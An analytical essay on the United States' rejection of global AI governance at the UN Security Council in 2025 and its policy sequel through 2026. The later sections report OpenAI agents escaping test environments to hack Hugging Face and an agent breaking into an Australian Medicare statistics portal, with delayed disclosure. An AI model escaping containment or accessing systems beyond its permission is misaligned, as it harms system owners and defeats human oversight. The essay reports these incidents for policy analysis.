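# The United States' rejection of global AI governance at the UN Security Council, September 2025

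## What was before the Security Council in September 2025

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States in a UN Security Council debate on artificial intelligence in New York. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes him as saying that the United States totally rejects international bodies' efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The Council had before it a discussion paper from South Korea and a set of requests from the UN Secretary-General, but neither was a plan for such control. Four weeks earlier, the General Assembly, a different part of the UN, had created two advisory bodies on AI without a vote.

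### What the Council and the Assembly can do

The Security Council is the 15-member UN body responsible for international peace and security. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions or authorise military force. It has occasionally used its powers to make general rules. In 2004, resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In principle, the Council could make a similar rule about a dangerous use of AI.

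A substantive Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. No majority on the Council could therefore have imposed the centralized control Kratsios spoke of on the United States without its consent, whatever he meant by that.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, but the Assembly can only recommend action to states. Its decisions are binding within the UN, where it sets the budget and can create new bodies. It can therefore set up a panel of AI experts with a secretariat, but it cannot oblige a government or a company to follow the panel's advice. States can also use the Assembly to start work on a treaty, which binds the states that choose to join.

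Kratsios spoke at an open debate, a Council meeting where states outside the Council may also speak. Such a debate is not binding by itself. A formal outcome requires Council members to adopt a resolution or agree on a joint statement, and many open debates end with neither.

### South Korea's debate

The Republic of Korea held the Council's monthly rotating presidency in September 2025 and made AI the main event of its month. Its ambassador circulated a concept note beforehand as document S/2025/593. *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (Cha, 2025) described the purpose as giving states a platform "to exchange views" on the role of AI in peace and security. The note contained no draft resolution or other text for the Council to adopt.

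Korea put four questions to the speakers. It asked how states could use AI to advance peace, and how the Council could help keep the use of AI within international law, for instance in peacekeeping and early warning of conflict. It also asked which kinds of misuse were most urgent and what the Council could do about them with its existing tools. Finally, it asked how the Council could reinforce "ongoing United Nations and other international initiatives" for responsible AI. This last question came closest to governance in the sense Kratsios objected to, but in it Korea proposed no new authority.

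President Lee Jae Myung of Korea chaired the meeting, the Council's 10,005th. Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford University, briefed the members before the states spoke. Korea had asked delegations to speak for no more than three minutes, but so many signed up that the meeting ran over three days. The Council resumed on 25 September for another three hours, according to the video record in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), and again on 26 September. At that last sitting, the Turkish deputy foreign minister called it "one of the most popular debates", according to the United Nations' transcript.

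AI was still fairly new to the Council. *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, counts the September 2025 debate as the Council's third formal meeting on the subject, after those convened by Britain in July 2023 and the United States in December 2024. According to the preview, members disagreed beforehand about how much the Council should do. Some wanted it to keep up with the technology so that it could anticipate threats. Others preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialised forums, and Russia in particular worried about pre-empting existing talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. The United States was therefore not alone in doubting the Council's role, though Kratsios's objection was much broader than Russia's concern about which UN forum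 should handle AI.

### What Guterres asked for

Secretary-General António Guterres made the most concrete requests of the day. He set out four priorities, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

Guterres began with human control over the use of force. He again called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets without human control, and he wanted states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. He added that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humans must make any decision to use them.

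Guterres next asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks". His proposals under that heading were mostly military, although the phrase alone sounds like what Kratsios rejected. He said AI systems should comply with international law from design to decommissioning, armed forces should review the legality of their AI tools and keep a human accountable for them, and states should start a dedicated process on military AI, as he had recommended in a report to the Assembly.

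Guterres also asked governments, online platforms, media and civil society to work together against AI-generated deception in conflicts, such as deepfakes aimed at peace talks or elections. He wanted countries short of AI capacity to get training, access to computing power and voluntary financing.

None of this would have given one body the power to direct or restrict AI in many countries. A weapons treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the capacity money was voluntary. But the American worry had some basis, because Guterres had earlier been open to a stronger idea. According to the official record of the Security Council's December 2024 meeting, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), he recalled that in July 2023 he had welcomed calls for a new UN entity to help govern AI and administer agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". In September 2025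 he did not mention that entity. He pointed to the two bodies that the Assembly had just created, and called them practical tools for making AI safer and more accountable.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Those two bodies are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue). An advisory group appointed by Guterres recommended similar bodies in September 2024, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The group modeled the panel on existing international work to assess the risks of climate change and atomic radiation. World leaders accepted the idea the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Spain and Costa Rica then led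 months of negotiation over the details, which the UN General Assembly settled on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

Under the resolution, the Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General nominates them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and issue one summary report a year. The Assembly requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can describe the evidence on a risk but should not tell governments which policy to adopt.

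The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others. It lasts up to two days and is held alongside an already scheduled UN conference. The first was set for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants hear the Scientific Panel's report and discuss subjects such as safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source models, and how countries' rules can be made compatible. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary.

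Neither body can make rules, inspect laboratories, license models or punish anyone. The Assembly also confined both to the non-military domain, so the weapons questions that took up much of Guterres's speech are outside their remit. Both are also small. The UN Secretariat told the Assembly that the part of the work it could estimate so far would cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that. It could not yet estimate the cost of the meetings.

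One paragraph of the resolution goes a step beyond discussion. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting are to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue. Common understandings are far from binding rules, but the American delegation looked first to this paragraph, as would anyone who fears that a forum for discussion will slowly become a regulator.

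The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means the president asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the text and nobody objected. Under this procedure, delegations can then explain their positions for the record and "dissociate" from wording they dislike without blocking the rest. Argentina dissociated from the entire resolution, but the United States did not go that far. According to the automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), the US representative thanked Costa Rica and Spain for steering the text to consensus, then listed what the United States did not accept.

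The US representative rejected efforts by global bodies "to assert undue influence over AI governance" and said the United States understood the Scientific Panel to be a non-binding scientific process. The representative also objected to seeking common understandings in the Global Dialogue, saying that governments did not need to agree on any and that trying to do so would spoil an open and frank discussion. The United States dissociated itself from the resolution's references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The representative called the 2030 agenda "a program of soft global governance" inconsistent with American sovereignty.

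Four weeks before the Council debate, the United States had allowed both bodies to be created, on a narrow reading of their purpose. It could have called a vote on the AI resolution, as it did at the same meeting on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. It lost that vote 114 to 1. Its decision not to force a vote on AI is hard to reconcile with a view that a panel of scientists and an annual meeting already amount to centralized control, though it may only have seen no point in losing two votes that morning.

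### What Washington had said before

In 2024 the United States was among the main sponsors of AI diplomacy at the UN. It introduced resolution 78/265, the General Assembly's first stand-alone resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 21 March 2024. In the resolution, states committed themselves to promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI that respects human rights. It was a recommendation, like other Assembly resolutions of this kind.

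On 19 December 2024, a month before the Biden administration left office, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the Council's second formal meeting on AI. According to the UN Security Council record, he listed what Washington had done so far: voluntary safety commitments from American companies, a code of conduct for developers through the Group of Seven, guidelines for military AI that nearly 60 governments had endorsed, and a new network of national AI safety institutes. He also mentioned a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that the United States had signed that year with the European Union and nine other countries. He said the Council's members would have to use "our collective power to help set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI".

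"Eventually" is vague, Blinken proposed no resolution, and nearly everything on the list apart from the treaty was voluntary. Even so, he told the Security Council, as US secretary of state, that enforcing international norms on AI would one day be part of its work. Nine months later, in the same chamber, Kratsios rejected the idea of international bodies taking control of AI.

Party does not fully explain the difference, because before 2025 administrations of both parties had been willing to sign up to shared principles that did not bind them. As CSIS points out, the first Trump administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019, and in 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a forum for governments and experts, both of which were non-binding.

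That changed soon after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, the United States declined to sign the closing declaration, a non-binding text that China signed. CSIS observes that American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance at that stage, and it sees the sharper break in the Security Council speech. The break appears to have come slightly earlier. At the August meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, the American representative was already telling the Assembly that progress lay in sovereignty and independence, "not global governance nor technocratic control".

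## What the United States rejected, and how far the rejection reaches

Kratsios spoke for less than five minutes, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving commentary from a Virginia think tank. The rejection took up one sentence. He spent most of the rest on American technology and did not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue by name.

### The statement in order

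According to the United Nations transcript, Kratsios began with American leadership, saying that the United States was committed to "the most innovative AI ecosystem in the world" and that the administration had a duty to ensure the technology benefited the country's own citizens. He then named the three pillars of the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 strategy: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

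Kratsios then turned to military uses, saying the United States would lead in building frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and in applying them to national security. He expected AI to help soldiers and political leaders decide faster and understand events more clearly. He also acknowledged that misuse could "erode deterrence", destabilise relations between states and strengthen "systems of political control and social engineering".

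He offered US law as the safeguard against misuse, saying that AI in national security would meet the highest standards of privacy, civil liberties and transparency "found in the laws of the United States". He did not mention international law or the weapons treaty that Guterres had just asked for. He added that American companies were leading the way in making AI reliable.

He then rejected centralized control by international bodies. He said a good future with AI would come not from "bureaucratic management" but from citizens who are free and know their duties, from "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", and from sovereign, independent countries. So he still left room for cooperation between governments.

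He warned that over-regulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He described social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as "ideological fixations" that get in the way of progress. Bengio had told the same meeting, no more than about an hour earlier, that AI might one day escape human control.

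Kratsios ended by saying that the United States would help allies and trading partners build their own AI systems with American technology, through an export programme. He wanted to do this by "dealmaking and diplomacy", and he called on all members of the Council to do the same as individual states, but asked nothing of the Council itself.

### "And" or "in"

Sources differ on the wording of the key sentence. Axios (2025) and an NBC News report, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, quote Kratsios as rejecting efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United Nations transcript and the UN's press summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, have "centralized control in global governance of AI".

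If the word is "and", Kratsios rejected both centralized control and global governance itself. Rejecting global governance is much broader, since many people use the term for any shared arrangement, including voluntary principles and annual conferences. If the word is "in", he rejected only centralized control within global governance. A state could hold that view and still support a great deal of global governance, as long as no single body was in charge.

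Both UN texts carry a notice that they are not official records. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which also misspells Kratsios as "Krachios" and "Krachulz", and it could easily have mistaken a quickly spoken "and" for "in". Such an error is less likely in the press summary, which is an edited text. But Kratsios's later words favour the wider version. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that the administration had "now said many times" that it totally rejected global governance of AI. That sentence did not mention centralized control.

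The rejection has limits under either wording. He objected to efforts "by international bodies", which does not obviously cover an agreement that two or twenty governments make among themselves. He also objected to bodies that "assert" something, and a scientific panel that reviews research asserts very little, unless you think its advice will turn into pressure.

### Four things the phrase could cover

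"Global governance of AI" could mean binding international rules, an international regulator, shared voluntary norms, or forums for discussion and scientific advice. Kratsios did not say which he meant.

Guterres was proposing a treaty with binding rules on autonomous weapons systems. No UN body could bind the United States to those rules, because it could stay out of the treaty and veto any Security Council resolution imposing them.

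The most natural meaning of "centralized control" is an international regulator with the power to inspect laboratories, license models or punish violations. No UN body was proposing one in September 2025. Among the briefers, Bengio, who spoke as an outside expert, came closest. He told the Council that he and some 200 others had just backed international "red lines" against unacceptable AI risks, and that countries that do not trust each other would need technical means to verify any agreement, as they did with nuclear weapons. He wanted governments to have "substantial visibility and control" over the technology, but he did not ask for a UN agency to have it.

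One proposal was for shared voluntary norms. Guterres urged governments and others to take a full part in the Global Dialogue and use it to develop worldwide norms grounded in human rights. The UN cannot make any state follow such norms, but the American worry is stronger here than it first appears, because voluntary wording can later become law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in wording that closely follows the OECD's non-binding principles. An American company that sells in Europe can therefore face legal duties whose wording began in a voluntary text.

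The Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel already existed, at least on paper, to provide a forum and scientific advice. Neither can compel anyone, but such bodies are the only kind of governance the UN can set up over American objections, because the United States has no veto in the General Assembly.

Kratsios may have been rejecting binding rules or a regulator, which no UN body could force on the United States. He may also have meant norms, forums and advice, which were real projects but had no power to control anybody.

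Commentators disagreed from the start about how far the rejection reached. The Lexington Institute read it narrowly, to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, also friendly to the administration, said President Trump had rejected "any form of global governance of AI". Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* said the US argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage the technology and that countries should keep control of their own policies. CSIS thought the administration was resolved to minimise the role of international bodies altogether. It pointed out that the AI Action Plan had called for countering Chinese influence inside such bodies, which a country could also do by leading them. The administration's actions before and after the speech are better evidence of the rejection's scope than the wording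 of the speech.

### A verification system for biological weapons

On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios spoke, Trump addressed the General Assembly. He pledged to promote a "trusted AI verification system" to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, according to a digest of NBC News reporting on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The convention, a 1970s treaty, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections.

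A system that checks whether states are keeping a treaty is a strong form of international governance, because the rules are binding and someone has to judge compliance. So the administration did not oppose binding international rules in every field, nor did it oppose helping to enforce them.

But the proposal is only limited evidence that the United States would accept international rules for AI, because it would use AI to check for weapons without subjecting AI developers to checks. A government can want AI to help enforce a weapons ban and still oppose international rules for AI. The pledge also left open who would run the system and whose models it would use. An American system under American control would be consistent with Kratsios's speech. If the system were shared and run by an international secretariat, however, the United States would have to accept some of the international governance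 it was objecting to, because other states would probably not trust a verdict from a model they could not examine.

### The vote on the panel, and New Delhi

The United States let the General Assembly create the Scientific Panel in August 2025. When the Assembly voted on the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against.

That vote decided only the membership of an advisory panel and created no binding rule or regulator. A government that objected only to centralized control could therefore have voted yes or abstained. The vote against the list more likely reflected a general objection to the UN's role than a dispute over the names or how the Secretary-General chose them, because the administration was attacking the panel's sister body in the same month.

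That attack came at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where Kratsios led the American delegation. He spoke on 20 February, before an expected joint statement by leaders, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. In the White House text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he named the Global Dialogue among the many international forums that he said kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". The Dialogue did not hold its first working session until 6 and 7 July, in Geneva, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, according to Brookings. So Kratsios was objecting to the forum's purpose and tone rather than to anything its participants had agreed.

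He went further than he had in New York, saying that AI governance "must be local" and that countries should not join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, this objection covers all four meanings of global governance, including the forums, because it treats non-binding efforts as symbolic and binding ones as a sacrifice of self-determination.

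Yet the same speech included a fair amount of international cooperation. Kratsios announced an initiative for open, industry-led standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He also said that a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay for AI. The World Bank is formally part of the UN system, but it lends money, and the United States is its largest shareholder. Neither the standards nor the fund gives a majority of other governments a say over American companies.

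Four months later, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg put the position more softly. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), he told an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The administration had not "yet adjudicated" how to do so. Helberg thus left open cooperation that Kratsios's phrase "totally reject" had seemed to rule out, at least on specific harms and with chosen partners.

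### Back at the Council in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, a year after the Korean debate, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on a narrower subject, the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on those risks, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons.

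The risk had also become less speculative since Kratsios called it an ideological fixation. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The Scientific Panel described the incident in a brief published as the Assembly session opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

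The heads of the American companies asked for more international coordination than their government wanted. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and for fast incident-reporting systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that he told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with ways for states to verify each other's commitments. He also wanted a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Bengio, by then co-chair of the Scientific Panel,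 asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism.

Amodei's verification proposal resembles the one Trump made the year before, but it would have states check AI as well as use it, a step the administration had not taken.

Kratsios again spoke for the United States. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him as saying that international dialogue on AI, "in this forum and in others", could not "be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework.

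By using the word "drift", Kratsios treated dialogue as acceptable, even in the Security Council, and governance as something that dialogue might turn into. This is milder than his position in New Delhi, where he had attacked a dialogue for its general atmosphere. It is also close to what the American delegation said in August 2025, when it accepted the Global Dialogue but objected to participants agreeing on common understandings. On this view, governments may talk at the UN but should not come away with a shared position. That is coherent but hard to maintain in practice, because even a common definition of an incident, which Bengio wanted so that countries could compare reports, is a modest shared position.

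### The arrangement with China

On the same day, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, began a three-day state visit to Washington. The visit ended with an agreement on AI between the two governments that had disagreed most openly at the Council. The White House said they had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical, except that China's uses the term "AI" and puts the next meeting "in" November rather than "by" November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two commitments.

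In these clauses the governments promise to talk and to keep a communication channel open, but they do not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or provide for any inspection. Economic officials had gone somewhat further in preparatory meetings in New York, where they discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Wu (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought such working arrangements could keep problems from escalating. The Center on International Cooperation called the AI deal narrow.

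Even if the arrangement is narrow, it rules out the broadest interpretation of the American position, that the United States objects to all cooperation. The United States agreed to cooperate with its main rival on AI risk, including incidents of the kind that Altman, Amodei and Bengio had raised at the Council that week. The arrangement is weaker evidence about the American position on binding rules, because it contains none. It fits best with an objection to the venue, because with two parties, no majority can outvote the United States, no secretariat can widen the agenda, and either side can stop responding.

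The rejection leaves countries other than the United States and China worse off. After the 2025 speech, Axios warned that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to handle AI disasters. A US channel to Beijing gives Australia no right to be told about an American company's agent inside its health database, and each government in that position would have to seek its own arrangement with Washington.

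## The case from innovation and sovereignty, and its roots in the AI Action Plan

Most of the argument Kratsios made at the Security Council came from *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. He had already presented it that summer at a Washington think tank, at a ministerial meeting in South Korea and in the US Senate. The plan is a strategy for winning the AI race. In a statement at the front of the plan, President Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

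### The plan and the speech

The innovation pillar is mostly about removing regulation. Under the plan, federal agencies would find and repeal rules that hold AI back, and consider limiting AI funding for US states whose AI laws they judge too restrictive. The infrastructure pillar would speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants.

The third pillar, international diplomacy and security, has seven headings in the official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, the first of which is about exports. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the United States should sell every layer of its AI technology, from chips to finished applications, along with its technical standards, to any country willing to join an American "AI alliance". The drafters warned that those countries would otherwise turn to rivals.

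Under the next heading, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the AI Action Plan names the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20, among others. It says that too many of their efforts had promoted burdensome regulations or vague "codes of conduct" at odds with American values, or had been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Most of the remaining headings concern export controls. Washington would ask allies to adopt its controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and could use tariffs against those that sold China products that American companies could not sell there.

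Much of the Security Council speech has a counterpart in the plan:

| Kratsios at the Security Council | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Full-stack packages for allies and trading partners | Export of the full stack to members of an American "AI alliance" |
| Over-regulation stifles innovation | AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" |
| Social equity and "climate catastrophism" are ideological fixations | A federal guide to AI risk should drop diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change |
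| Total rejection of centralized control by international bodies | Use of American influence inside those bodies to argue for lighter governance |

The last row is a poor match because, although the plan criticises international bodies, it also tells American diplomats to "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches" that favour innovation, which assumes that some international governance will exist. The harder line appeared less than two weeks after the plan, on 5 August, in Incheon, South Korea. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) told Asia-Pacific governments that progress lay in "sovereignty and independence, not global governance and technocratic control". The American delegate used nearly the same words in the General Assembly three weeks later. The speech therefore takes its export offer and its dislike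 of regulation from the plan, but goes further than the plan in its opposition to international bodies.

### How the export programme works

The idea of selling AI as a bundle came from Kratsios's failed attempt, during the first Trump administration, to persuade foreign ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. At the think-tank event, published as CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he recalled that he thought the Western equipment was better, but the United States had no complete package to offer and the ministers did not want to buy. He expected the stakes to be higher with AI because governments would feed their citizens' tax and health records into whichever models they bought.

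Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), on the day the plan came out. Under the order, companies form a consortium and propose a package with five layers: computing hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. They must name the countries they want to sell to, explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, and comply with US export controls. The Secretary of Commerce selects the packages, and federal agencies can then support them with loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance.

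The administration took more than eight months to ask for full packages, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia on 16 November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), where "SI" is short for "super intelligence". American diplomats now offer these packages to foreign buyers from what the department calls a "menu", and the chosen companies get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. The department was due to open applications on 30 November for support on single deals, which need not include every layer.

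For example, the package from Salesforce, a business software company, combines its own cloud system, hosted on US infrastructure, with data management software and AI agents that run on models from Salesforce or other companies.

It is too early to know how many governments will buy, or whether they would have bought anyway. At the CSIS event, the interviewer, Gregory Allen, suggested to Kratsios that foreign customers were already queuing for American AI. Kratsios replied that many governments want AI without knowing exactly what to order, and that American development lenders, used to financing planes and ports, had to learn to finance technology. Almost a year later, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue on its own.

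### Premise 1: decisions on AI belong to sovereign nations

Kratsios did not explain in New York why nations should decide. The obvious reason is accountability, because voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but not an international secretariat.

Bengio had already given the Council the main objection. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the risks of AI were "not a problem confined to a single nation's border". A country can regulate its own developers well and still be harmed by a system built elsewhere. He also used sovereignty to argue against the American conclusion, warning states not to cede theirs to AI companies "or the models they deploy". He asked for software and hardware verification tools to make agreements on such risks workable.

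Kratsios could fairly answer that governments can deal with cross-border risks without a central body, through agreements with each other, which he had not ruled out. He could add that the technology for verifying compliance was unfinished, as Bengio acknowledged, and that a treaty nobody can verify mainly restrains the states that would have behaved well without it.

But the administration's AI Action Plan proposes using location features on advanced chips to make sure they are not in "countries of concern". The same features could help governments verify an AI treaty. The United States is therefore not well placed to dismiss verification as impractical, though it may still object to others doing it.

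### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, about the access twelve weeks later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

The direct harm seems to have been small. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese likewise said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He was angrier about the delay. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls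 OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that he described the breach in a UN speech and complained directly to Sam Altman.

On its own, Australia could have protected the portal better and watched it more closely. It could also fine any AI company that does business in Australia and fails to report an intrusion within a few days. That threat would have some effect on OpenAI, which has Australian customers to lose. But a reporting deadline only helps once the company knows what its agent has done, and a developer with no Australian business could ignore it. Above all, Australia has no authority to inspect an American laboratory or tell it how to contain its agents before something goes wrong.

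The United States has the authority to order American companies to contain their agents and to warn foreign governments quickly, or could give itself that authority by law. This would still be national control, but the government exercising it would answer to American voters, while the system the agent entered was Australian.

An international regulator might not have done much better, because some of the delay was Australia's own. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that showed hold-ups in Canberra. If the two governments had promised to pass on such reports within days, that would have dealt with much of the problem. The case is evidence against purely local AI governance, but only weak evidence for a powerful global body. It better supports a common reporting rule, which would also protect countries with less influence in Washington than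 Australia has.

### Premise 2: over-regulation centralizes power and helps tyrants

This premise is hard to deny if taken literally, because "over-regulation" means too much regulation. The disagreement is about which rules are excessive. Kratsios gave no example at the Council, but in Incheon he had named the "European model of fear and overregulation" and said that countries following it would fall behind.

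He did not explain how regulation centralizes power either, but it plausibly could in at least two ways. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance tests that small ones cannot, so heavy rules can protect dominant companies. And if one body could restrict AI in many countries, authoritarian governments would have a strong reason to try to control that body. The AI Action Plan's complaint about Chinese companies and surveillance standards is a milder version of that fear.

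Choi suggested in her briefing that power had already become concentrated for a different reason. She told the Council that developers had focused mostly on scaling, or training ever larger models on more data with more computing power. Few can afford this, so "a mere handful companies in just a few countries" build the most advanced models. If high costs are the cause, removing regulation will not end the concentration. Bengio shared Choi's concern, and warned that very capable AI could give a few companies, countries or individuals a strategic advantage over everyone else.

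The administration can answer that a company facing competitors has less power than a government that can ban a product, and that the AI Action Plan supports wider access to the technology. The plan backs open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and cheaper computing for American universities and start-ups. Choi also wanted shared computing, along with smaller models that need less of it. Unlike the administration, she wanted governments and international bodies to pay for research that the market neglects, and to include countries that cannot afford advanced AI.

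In *AI've Got a Plan* (2025), his statement to a Senate subcommittee two weeks before the Council meeting, Kratsios asked Congress to prevent "balkanized rulemaking that chokes product adoption", meaning separate AI rules in different US states. This is awkward for his case against global governance, because one of the usual arguments for common international rules is that if fifty sets of rules are bad for innovation, nearly two hundred should be worse. Kratsios could reply that American states share an elected Congress, while the world has no equivalent. He could also say that when countries regulate differently, everyone can see which approach works, but if a global rule is mistaken, there is no other country to compare with. I think this reply is reasonable for rules about products, but weaker for dangers that cross borders, where one country's failed experiment can harm its neighbours.

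### Premise 3: fears about equity, climate and existential risk obstruct progress

Kratsios grouped three different concerns under one label. On equity, Choi told the Council that leading models work worse in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions, and that developers cannot fix this by patching models afterwards. This is a product defect for a government considering an American package. In Incheon, Kratsios had promised buyers "technical customization", which would have to include their languages.

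Guterres warned the Council that the energy and water demands of large models could create new tensions. The AI Action Plan also predicted that AI would need far more electricity, but it treated environmental permitting as the obstacle and proposed loosening it.

The sharpest conflict is over existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently escape human control. Bengio told the Council that scientists do not know how to build AI that will reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people, and that governments should prepare for a loss of control even if the probability is small. The AI Action Plan similarly describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and proposes a research programme on interpreting and controlling them. It also directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, to work with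 developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

The biosecurity section goes further still and would require federally funded laboratories to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The AI Action Plan also describes working with allies as essential so that other countries adopt such measures.

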